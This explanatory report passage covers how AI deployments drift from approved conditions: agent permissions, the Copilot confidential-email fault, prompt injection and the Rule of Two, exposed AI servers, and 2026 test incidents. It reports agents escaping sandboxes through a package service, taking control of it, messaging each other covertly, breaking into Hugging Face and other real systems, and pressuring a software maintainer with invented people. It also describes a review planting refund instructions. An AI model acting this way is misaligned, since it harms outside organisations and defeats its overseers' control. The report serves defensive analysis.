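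Human approval is also becoming less common. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70 per cent of whom said they now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. An agent that reviewers approved on the condition that a person authorise its actions may now be acting without that authorisation.

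### Narrowing what an agent can do

The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the rights its task requires. Giving each agent its own identity makes this practical, because administrators can then restrict the agent without restricting its operator, and the logs record which of them did what. AWS offers a lighter alternative that lets customers write rules treating an agent's requests differently from the developer's own, if those requests come through servers that AWS runs for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Such a rule presumably would not apply to an agent that runs ordinary commands with the engineer's credentials.

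A separate identity for the agent would not have protected PocketOS, because its agent picked up somebody else's token. A short-lived token might have, because it could have expired before the agent found it. Railway now recommends a connection that uses short-lived tokens, leaves none on the user's disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. Expiry would have helped less at Amazon, where the engineer was presumably signed in with valid credentials. Amazon needed to give the role fewer permissions.

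It is hard to know in advance what an agent will need. Illumio's executive told Zorz that organisations therefore plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, but rarely do. They can regularly compare the permissions they have granted with those the agent has used, and remove the unused ones. After three months, the shop would find that its agent had never issued a refund under "billing corrections" and could remove the grant from the agent. The comparison has to use the agent's own records, because the telephone staff use that grant every day and their activity would make it look necessary. The comparison also comes too late for an agent that misuses a new permission in its first week, and it can lead an administrator to remove a permission the agent needs only once a year.

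Amazon's main fix was mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Review can also be slow. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026), which draws on AWS's interviews with 154 executives, reports that some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. It recommends starting an agent with human approval, widening its autonomy as it proves reliable, and setting security limits outside the agent. A company can keep the approval queue short by reserving the second approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and by making fewer actions irreversible, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay. The shop could let its agent issue refunds of up to $100 at once and hold larger ones for staff to review.

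## New data sources and exposed endpoints: Microsoft 365 Copilot and AI servers open to the internet

The agents at Amazon and PocketOS did damage because they had too much power over other systems. An AI system can also leave its envelope because new text reaches the model or new people can reach the system. At the shop, condition 3 limits the agent to reading the help articles and the current customer's orders, and condition 5 restricts its use to signed-in customers. Both conditions can fail while the model, the tools and the agent's role stay as the reviewers approved them.

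### How an assistant decides what to read

Many companies give their staff an assistant that answers questions from the company's own emails and files. Like the shop's agent, it uses retrieval, but it also filters the results. The search index records who may open each item, and the software discards any item that the employee asking the question isn't allowed to open. The filter must run before the model gets the passages, because a model may repeat anything in its input, even if it is instructed not to.

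Administrators can add another filter for material that an employee may read but the assistant may not process. If M is the set of items that match the question, U the set that the user may open, and X the set that administrators have closed to the assistant, the assistant may draw on

R = (M ∩ U) − X

An approval worded "the assistant shows people only what they are entitled to see" covers U but not X, which is the part that failed at Microsoft in early 2026.

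### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software. A customer can label an email "Confidential" and stop Copilot from processing anything with that label by setting a *data loss prevention* policy, a rule about where sensitive material may go. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test in which such a policy worked. The writer sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

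For at least two weeks, the rule did not work in two folders, Sent Items and Drafts, and Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails that it found there. Customers first reported this on 21 January, and Microsoft's advisory of 3 February describes it as still happening and attributes it to a "code issue". Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that the two folders presumably held whole threads, including other people's messages.

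Microsoft told the BBC, in a statement quoted by GMX, that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact" and that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. It had also sent a configuration update to business customers worldwide. The claim about access is plausible, since U still held. But the claim about policies is hard to reconcile with a policy that had no effect in two folders, unless Microsoft meant only that customers' settings had not changed. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* objects that the user's clearance was irrelevant, because the policies existed to keep the AI away from the content. If a law firm had approved Copilot on the condition that it never processed labelled mail, the firm would have been outside its envelope even if no employee saw a forbidden email.

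An administrator who compared the firm's settings with the baseline would have found the policy in place as approved. Office365ITPros was among the affected customers, and its writer noticed only when a reader left a comment, after Microsoft had fixed the fault. The Project Bunny message suggests a better check. A customer could keep a labelled message about an invented project in every folder and have a program ask Copilot about it each day. This would test how Copilot behaves, which comparing settings can't do, but only for the folders and labels the customer included.

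### Oversharing

*Oversharing* is a different problem, in which both filters work but U is too large. Suppose that five years ago someone in personnel saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder the whole company can open. It did no harm because nobody knew where it was. Then the company introduces an assistant, an employee asks it what the sales team earns, and it finds the spreadsheet and answers. The assistant worked as designed, but the reviewers had relied, probably without realising it, on the file being hard to find.

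A daily Project Bunny test would not detect this. Someone has to review the access rights, which fewer than half of the respondents to the Syskit survey had fully done before deploying AI tools. Office365ITPros notes that Microsoft 365 has features that restrict what the AI can use, but customers have to configure them. Closing a whole document library to the assistant is quicker than correcting the rights on every file in it, but it leaves the spreadsheet open to anyone who finds it. Staff also keep sharing new files after any review.

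### Instructions hidden in data

A new source also changes who can write to the model. The model receives its system prompt, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one run of text. Developers can mark where the passages begin and end and train the model to treat them only as information, but they can't guarantee that it will. Planting text that a model then follows as an instruction is called *prompt injection*, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it as a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all language models. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) records a flaw in Copilot, since patched, that combined prompt injection with ordinary web weaknesses to steal emails.

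Access filters don't stop instructions hidden in emails. If a stranger sends an employee such an email, the filter lets it through because the employee is entitled to read it.

Meta's rule accepts that some injections will succeed and limits what they can achieve. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
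- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not act on its own, and a person or another reliable check has to approve its actions. In Meta's example, an email assistant reads a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, has no real inbox to forward, or needs the user's approval for each message to a new recipient.

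The rule makes a good approved condition because a reviewer can check it without testing the model. Give each property the value 1 if the agent has it and 0 if not, and the condition is

a + b + c ≤ 2

The value of a is 1 if outsiders can write to at least one of the agent's sources. The shop could list the sources, record who can write to each, and have a program recalculate the sum whenever someone adds a new one.

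### What the review feed does to the shop's approval

The support agent can read customers' orders, so b is 1, and it can issue refunds, so c is 1. The reviewers set a to 0 because the shop's own staff write the help articles. They also judged that a signed-in customer counts as the agent's user rather than an outsider, even though some customers are fraudsters. Their reasons were that customers can reach only their own orders and that the testers had measured how often a customer could talk the agent into a wrongful refund.

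When the content team connects the public review feed, a becomes 1 and the sum is 3. The approval no longer covers the agent, even though nobody has changed the model, the prompt or the tools. The closed network still keeps customers' details inside the shop, but a refund needs no network access, and someone can write in a review of the kettle that everyone who asks about it is owed one. The testers' two successes in 400 attempts don't measure this risk, because the testers typed messages as customers and planted nothing in the documents. One review can affect every conversation about the product. If 1,000 customers ask about the kettle and the agent follows the planted line 5 per cent of the time, the shop pays out up to $5,000, mostly to people who never tried to cheat it.

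The shop can disconnect the feed, or it can require staff approval for refunds in any session that has retrieved a review. It could also give the reviews to a separate agent that answers product questions and has no access to orders or refunds. That works only if the second agent's answers never reach the first, because they could contain an instruction planted in a review.

### Objections to the Rule of Two

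Meta concedes that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. As far as anyone has reported, the agent at PocketOS had read nothing hostile, so it could have complied with the rule and still deleted the database.

Evoke Security (2025) argues that human approval just moves the burden to the user, an approach it says is known to fail. This is a fair objection when approvals are frequent, because an employee with 200 refunds to confirm in a morning will soon stop reading them. Meta hopes that a second model might eventually supervise instead, but the shop would then be relying on a model's judgement again, which the rule was meant to avoid.

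Meta's original diagram, reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every pair of properties "Safe", but the only assurance in the text is that the agent will avoid the worst consequences of prompt injection. An agent with A and C but no private data could still send spam in the company's name.

The rule has two more limitations as a condition of approval. It ignores degree, so c is 1 whether the refund cap is $100 or $10,000. It also applies to a single session, while some agents keep notes between sessions. If an agent copies a planted instruction into its notes on Monday, the instruction can take effect on Tuesday in a session that seems to contain only trusted text, so the shop would have to count such notes as an untrusted source. Because of these limitations, a sum of 2 is a poor reason to grant an approval, although a sum of 3 is a good reason to reopen one.

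### AI servers that answer strangers

Condition 5 fails when people the reviewers never considered can reach the system. Researchers have measured how common this is by scanning the internet for AI servers that respond to anyone.

Much of this work concerns Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer. Ollama has no built-in login. This is safe enough with an ordinary installation, which by default accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. But many people run Ollama in Docker, software that packages a program with everything it needs, and the standard Docker setup makes Ollama listen on all of the machine's network connections. Tutorials often recommend the same setting so that users can reach the model from another device. Anyone on the internet can then use the model unless a firewall blocks them.

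*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a year of daily scans for such servers, starting in February 2025. The scans tried Ollama's usual port at every IPv4 address and requested the version and model list from each server that responded, without sending any prompts. They found 152,137 addresses over the year, but an average of 13,254 a day, and 16,059 on the last day. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and the median address appeared on five.

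The larger figure reported in the press, 175,108 Ollama hosts, is a cumulative count over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, found that a core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity.

Default settings probably explain much of this. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports that exposed Ollama servers answered 80 per cent of the researchers' requests, while servers running vLLM, which companies use for production work, answered under 3 per cent. People who choose vLLM may also be more experienced, so the software may not account for the whole difference.

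Over 48 per cent of SentinelLABS's hosts advertised that they could call tools, and SentinelLABS rates the combination of tools and open access as the most severe risk it found. But Ollama reports only whether a model can produce a tool call, and the program that sent the request has to run the function. A stranger who connects directly to Ollama therefore gets back the text of a call, and no function runs. The danger arises where somebody has put a complete agent, with its own tools and documents, at an open address, and the scan can't show how many people have done so.

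Owners rarely update these servers. For five known security flaws, Xu and colleagues found that only 0.4 to 2.9 per cent of vulnerable addresses later ran a repaired version. The overall share of outdated servers still fell for most of the flaws, mainly because newer servers replaced old ones that disappeared. Looking only at the totals would therefore give the false impression that owners were installing the repairs.

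OpenClaw, a personal agent that connects to its owner's email and calendar, spread even faster. It is meant to accept connections only from the owner's machine. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 instances on the public internet on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most required a token, so a stranger could see the login page but not use the agent. The token was not always enough protection. SecurityScorecard found 28,663 addresses with exposed control panels and judged 12,812 instances vulnerable to a complete takeover, according to Techzine.

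Later counts differ widely. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives 63,070 live instances on 31 March, well below the February peak, while *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 at about the same time. The lower figure is easier to trust because it includes only machines that responded to a probe that day. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to Docker misconfiguration, cloud deployment and users' deliberate choices.

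### Open tool servers

Servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools, are a more direct risk than Ollama because they run the tools themselves. An MCP server sends a connecting program a list of its tools and runs them on request, often with stored credentials for a database or another service. The first version of the protocol had no login. Later versions support a login, but many operators leave it out.

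Four groups measured these servers in different ways. For *MCP Servers on the Internet*, Censys collected the servers' lists of tools but ran none of the tools. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, took 28,715 candidates from security search engines and kept those that completed the protocol's opening exchange. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested how servers behaved when called. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, also covers what anonymous callers could get the tools to return.

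| Source | Servers | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12,520 services on 28 April 2026 | 91% offered at least one tool; 687 services appeared to offer control of the underlying system |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 41% had no login of any kind |
| Padilla | 414 servers tested in July 2026 | 92% lacked OAuth |
| Wiz | Exposed servers in cloud environments | About 70% listed their tools to anyone; about 42% returned real data; about 10% exposed a sensitive system |

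The 41 and 92 per cent figures are closer than they look. OAuth is one standard way of logging in and granting limited access. Zhou and colleagues found that another 29 per cent of servers relied on fixed tokens or keys, which Padilla's measure would count as lacking OAuth even though they aren't open. Padilla could also run full tests only on servers that allowed them, so open servers were probably over-represented.

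Open servers are often harmless, and most of those that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Censys found a server named "prod-corp-mcp-server" that seemed to expose numerous API keys, but concluded that it was most likely a decoy for attackers or a made-up test. Censys inferred what servers did from the names of their tools, so its count of 687 is based on the functions they advertised.

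According to Wiz, about one in six cloud environments that use MCP expose at least one server. Usually, a developer builds the credentials into the server, the cloud service gives it a public address by default, and nobody adds a login. Wiz found that nearly all the exposed servers use the original version of MCP, from before the protocol had a login, whereas Censys found 89 per cent on the March 2025 version. A server normally replies with the version the caller requests, if it supports that version, so the two scanners may have requested different ones.

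Misuse of an exposed server is hard to notice because the server sends the database normal requests with its usual credentials, so no failed logins set off an alarm. If a developer at the shop exposed a test endpoint for the order-lookup tool, the database would record a thief's lookups as the agent's own.

### McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey has an internal assistant, Lilli, that answers staff questions from the firm's own research. In early 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells AI-driven security testing, used its own agent to test the firm's systems. The Stack reports that the agent found 22 endpoints that required no login, one of which had a flaw that gave access to the production database. CodeWall (2026) says that it made the discovery on 28 February and notified McKinsey on 1 March, and that McKinsey closed the endpoints on 2 March.

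CodeWall claims that 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files were accessible. McKinsey (2026) confirms the vulnerability, but says that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data. Both accounts may be right. The commentary *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* (2026) points out that CodeWall does not distinguish between what its agent could have reached, what it did reach and what it took, and publishes no proof of the totals.

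The database reportedly also held Lilli's system prompts in a form that an intruder could rewrite. At the shop, a breach of condition 5 could therefore lead directly to a breach of condition 1, which fixes the prompt. If the shop reviews prompts before release but the agent loads them from a database, anyone who can write to the database can bypass the review.

CodeWall's founder, who has a competing product to sell, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the problem for more than two years. If that is true, the endpoints may have been open from early on. In that case, Lilli's reviewers would have been wrong about the login from the start, so the system would not have drifted from a sound approval.

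### Looking from outside and from inside

*Outside-in scanning* means testing one's own systems from a machine outside the network. SANS, a security training organisation, advises administrators to use such a machine to request the list of models from each of their hosts. If a host responds, its model is open to everyone. Administrators don't need to know the firewall or Docker settings to run the test, because it measures their combined effect.

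Internet scans miss a good deal. Xu and colleagues covered only IPv4 and Ollama's usual port. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) scanned home and office gateways on IPv6, the newer address system, and confirmed a single open Ollama server, but such devices rarely run models and the wider IPv6 internet remains largely unmeasured. Censys could reach 38.5 per cent of its MCP services only by using the right hostname, so a scan of IP addresses alone would have missed them. A weekly scan has about a one-in-seven chance of catching a server that is open for a single day, and 42 per cent of the servers that Padilla confirmed in one round had gone three days later. Finding that a server rejects anonymous requests also reveals little about what signed-in users can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions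 are authorised, and an anonymous scan can't test whether one signed-in customer can read another's orders.

An *asset inventory* is a list of an organisation's machines, programs and endpoints, compiled internally, usually from its cloud account records. It can include servers on unusual ports, servers that only staff can reach, and the name of the person responsible for each. Outside scanners often can't identify that person. SentinelLABS, for example, could not classify the network of nearly a fifth of the hosts it studied. But an inventory covers only the accounts connected to it, so a developer's laptop or private cloud account will be missing. Censys found one tool server that apparently ran on a personal laptop and offered full command access to it. An inventory can also list an endpoint as "internal" long after a firewall change has made it public.

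The shop should therefore use the inventory to decide what to scan. Every hour, a program outside the network could call each listed endpoint without logging in and record the time and the result. Any response other than a refusal would be a breach of condition 5. The scan would still miss a developer's forgotten test endpoint if it was neither on the list nor at another address the shop scanned.

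Xu and colleagues expect that contacting owners one at a time would do little across the internet as a whole, because the addresses change so quickly. They recommend safer defaults in the software and warnings from hosting companies, ten of which account for 47 per cent of the exposure they observed. The shop can set a safer default in its own cloud account by blocking public addresses unless somebody requests one. The developer who wants a test endpoint then has to ask for it, so the reviewers hear about the change before it takes effect.

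## Test environments that were less contained than assumed: OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, July 2026

The shop's fourth condition, no outbound network access, can fail even though it looks like the easiest of the six to verify. Between 21 July and 5 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real systems or people over the internet during cybersecurity tests. The three companies had intended the agents to have no internet access. The institute had deliberately granted access because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models.

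All of this happened in tests, not in a product that customers use. The testers wanted to measure the most a model could do, so they switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The model that did most of the damage at OpenAI was a research prototype that it never intended to release. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would attack anyone. They are better evidence about containment, because specialists set up the tests knowing they were measuring hacking ability.

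### The package service inside OpenAI's sandbox

OpenAI ran its tests in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers where an agent can run commands without affecting anything outside. In the ExploitGym test, the agent has to find and exploit software weaknesses. The approved condition was "no internet access", but agents often need extra software packages, which normally come from public websites. OpenAI therefore let the sandboxes connect to an internal package service that could fetch packages from outside. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that this was partly a security measure, since it reduced direct contact with the internet. In July, agents got out through the package service and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

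A route like this is an *indirect network path*. Firewall rules usually deal with pairs of machines, and specify whether A may open a connection to B. If an arrow stands for a permitted connection, OpenAI had removed

sandbox → internet

but had left

sandbox → package service → internet

An agent may be able to reach anything that a chain of connections leads to, however long the chain. A rule on direct access blocks only the direct connection. If a sandbox can reach ten shared services and each of those can reach ten other machines, there are 100 two-step chains. The teams that run the shared services can add more without knowing the sandbox exists.

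An agent can use a chain of permitted connections only if the service in the middle passes on what the agent wants. A package service should pass on only packages. OpenAI's block on internet access therefore depended on the package service working as intended, and it failed because the service had faults that OpenAI did not know about.

A reviewer can allow for unknown faults by treating every service that connects to both the sandbox and the internet as an open path until someone shows otherwise. By that standard the sandbox never met its condition, and a network diagram alone would have shown this. OpenAI writes that it had balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time, so it seems to have knowingly accepted the connection and underestimated what its models could do with it.

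The strict standard makes some work less convenient. Engineers could have a separate machine download approved packages in advance, so that the package service needs no outside connection, but agents then couldn't get unlisted packages. OpenAI went further and removed the package service from its research sandboxes. It now prohibits direct and indirect internet access for high-risk work, except through a service that supplies cached web content to specific workflows. That service is also shared, so reviewers have to ask the same question about it.

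The shop could have the same problem with email. Suppose the agent has no outbound access but can call an internal service that sends order confirmations. If the agent can choose the recipient and the text, it can send a customer's details to any email address, even though the firewall rules are still the ones the reviewers approved.

### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to discover that the condition had failed. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents in the package service, as well as instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the security response in July were unaware of this message board.

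On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reason, but signs of hacking are easy to dismiss when the test itself involves it.

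The agents' activity then overloaded the package service, which went down on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July, they rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The cybersecurity tests restarted on 7 July.

The repairs closed the known routes but left the package service connected to the internet. On 6 July, three attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed, which could easily have been mistaken for proof that the repair had worked. An attempt succeeded about 35 hours later, just after midnight UTC on 8 July. Agents then broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, running code on 41 of its production servers and downloading four private code repositories.

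Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not investigate its agents until another alert prompted it to on 19 July, and it connected them to the break-in on 20 July.

The decisions of 27 June and 7 July both wrongly required proof of danger rather than proof of safety. On 27 June, responders let the run continue because nothing had convinced them that it was dangerous. On 7 July, the tests restarted once the known faults were fixed, although the approval required that there be no way out at all. OpenAI has since reversed the default for its most severe alerts, and responders are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also drawing up clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

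OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. This may be too optimistic, because an incident is easier to catch once it has been studied. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of outside investigation at OpenAI's offices. Their review covers 26 June to 13 July and concentrates on the agents' behaviour, so the account of what staff saw in May, and of why detection took until 19 July, is OpenAI's own.

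### An open connection at Irregular

Irregular, a company that builds hacking exercises for AI developers, ran another set of tests in an environment that should have been sealed but was connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out. The models were told in their prompt that they had no internet access. In one exercise, the fictional target company's name matched a real domain, and models attacked the real company's website.

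After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

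OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had also attacked a real website from Irregular's environment. Meta disclosed an incident a day later, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). In a statement quoted by The News, Meta said its model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service after the same kind of misconfiguration. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the disclosed incidents to a single underlying issue.

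The condition had thus been false for at least some runs since January, and nobody noticed until July. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Irregular adds that the attacks usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring tools help little because they also flag the hacking the exercise calls for. Monitoring agents' behaviour could therefore take a very long time to reveal the open connection, which a tester could have found immediately by trying to load a web page from inside the environment.

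OpenAI's sandbox would have passed that simple test because direct connections failed. A test of condition 4 also has to cover indirect paths.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation. It also wants prompts that used to make claims, such as "You do not have internet access", to give instructions instead, such as "You should not access the internet". If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the false claim gives the model a reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new containment process.

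Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. It had changed its mind by September, after its researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real and found that the model, Claude Mythos 5, usually kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now also blames biased reasoning and recklessness, but still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

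Irregular had checked the fictional company's name when it designed the exercise but missed the match. Even a correct check can become outdated, because someone may later register a matching domain, so Irregular plans to repeat the check before each run.

### A judgement that the UK AI Security Institute did not revisit

The UK AI Security Institute's test environment was configured as staff intended. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks, on which seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking exercise. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

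In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

The institute gives the number of runs for the two models involved, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped:

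| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Some agents found and used what earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent and these figures are only rough rates. Still, a tester who had tried only the other five models would have seen no incidents in 44 runs, and might well have concluded that open access was safe.

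The institute seems to have made its judgement in a similar way. It writes that it had considered the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". A comparison with the baseline would not have shown a problem. The shop's condition 6 can fail in the same way when the supplier releases a more capable model.

An approval is less likely to go out of date unnoticed if it names the models it covers. If the institute had recorded that open access was acceptable "for these models", it would have had to reconsider access for each new model. OpenAI now has a rule of this kind, which requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The threshold works much like a safety performance indicator, since crossing it shows that an earlier claim may no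 longer hold.

Setting containment by capability thresholds is circular, because testers have to choose the containment before they have the results they need to judge how much is enough. Capability is also only part of the risk. When Anthropic recreated one of the Irregular incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. It is safer to reassess containment for every new model, and to start with tight containment that testers can loosen later.

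Tight containment makes the tests less realistic. Irregular argues that some exercises need controlled internet access because real attackers have it, and that a test without it could underestimate what a criminal could do with the model. The institute addresses this by building detailed network controls into its simulated networks and requiring a justification each time access is granted. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

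Tasks that were impossible, or seemed so, made the problem worse at both organisations. In some of the institute's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. At OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. "The agent can do the job with the tools it has" may therefore be worth adding to the approved conditions. At the shop, this condition would no longer hold if the order system went down and the agent started looking for another way to find a customer's parcel.

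### Safety results that depend on the prompt and the harness

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic prompts that OpenAI gives research models with the system prompt and *harness* of a commercial product. A harness is the software that supplies a model's instructions and runs its tool calls. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the commercial product's set-up could cut such attempts to less than 1 per cent of the baseline rate.

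That is 1 per cent of the original rate, not 1 per cent of runs. If a model made an attempt in 20 of every 100 runs with the generic prompt, it would do so less than once in every 500 runs with the production set-up. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. OpenAI also leaves unclear which product the figure applies to, naming Codex, its coding agent, in one passage and ChatGPT in others.

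If the finding holds up, a safety result applies only to the combination of model, prompt and harness that was tested. A company that tests a model inside its product then learns little about what the same model will do in a researcher's sandbox, where OpenAI had not applied all of its product safeguards. It learns equally little from the July intrusion about how the model will behave in Codex. Neither of OpenAI's rates would apply to a support agent that the shop built on the same model, because the shop would write its own prompt and harness.

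The shop's reviewers were therefore right to require, in condition 1, that the system prompt stay unchanged. If an employee later shortens the prompt to save money, the testers' result of two successes in 400 attempts no longer describes the agent. Repeating the tests is feasible for a failure that common, but harder for a rare one. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure occurs in fewer than one in 500 runs, testers need about 1,500 runs without a failure, and they must repeat them after every significant edit.

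Even at one in 500, an agent that handles 100,000 tasks would make about 200 attempts, so the network limits still have to hold.

A model may also behave differently in a test if it believes that nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the institute's exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often argued, with invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers count such behaviour as evidence against the model even when it mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

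### Testing the limits continuously

OpenAI concludes that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because production environments change rapidly. It says a guarantee can be broken by human error, by several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or by changes made by people who don't know that a system matters for security. The shop's review feed and its newly opened network were two changes of this kind.

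OpenAI recommends that organisations have their own AI agents constantly try to break their most important security guarantees, such as "nothing in this sandbox can reach the internet". An attempted escape tests the combined effect of all the settings, as a scan from outside the network does, and it can also expose faults in the shared services.

OpenAI is developing tools that use its models to test its research environments regularly, including shared services and how engineers have configured them. It is also adding automated probes that check whether controls work. Its existing security staff are carrying out the first assessments, and it plans to follow these with more autonomous, continuous testing.

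A weaker model's failure to escape a sandbox doesn't show that a stronger model would fail too. Anthropic therefore asks its partners to have the model they are about to test examine the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Even then, a failed escape is no stronger evidence that the sandbox is secure than the evidence the shop has for condition 6.

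Frequent testing limits how long a detectable gap can stay open. If the tests run every hour, a path that a careless change opens at noon should be found by one o'clock. Repeating the tests helps much less with a fault that the testing model is too weak to find, so the organisation also has to replace the testing model whenever a more capable one is available.

As a simpler first step, a program with the agent's permissions could try every hour to send a harmless message to an outside address that the shop controls, first directly and then through each internal service the agent can call. If a message arrives, condition 4 has failed, and the agent should stop until someone has found and closed the path.

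## Detecting drift with site reliability methods: the Claude quality faults of 2025 and 2026

Companies that run large online services already test them around the clock as part of *site reliability engineering*, a discipline that Google began in 2003 when it gave software engineers the job of keeping its services running. Reliability engineers look for drift by comparing a system's settings with a written record and by watching how the system behaves. Anthropic uses such methods, yet in 2025 and again in 2026 users noticed that Claude had become worse before the company's own tests detected it.

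### Comparing the settings with a record

Many engineering teams describe their infrastructure in text files that list the machines that should exist, the network connections that should be open and the rights each role should have. These files are the *declared configuration*, and whatever is running is the *actual configuration*. Every few minutes, a program called a controller compares the two and either restores the declared value or reports the difference to a person. Engineers call this loop *reconciliation*.

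Suppose the shop declares its $100 refund cap in a file, and a manager raises the cap to $500 on the payment system's settings page. The controller finds the mismatch on its next pass and resets the cap to $100. This works even if the manager doesn't know about the approval.

Automatic reversal can also do harm. If a night-shift employee spots a fraud and sets the cap to zero by hand, the controller will soon restore it to $100. The shop could have the controller reverse changes that loosen a limit but only report changes that tighten one.

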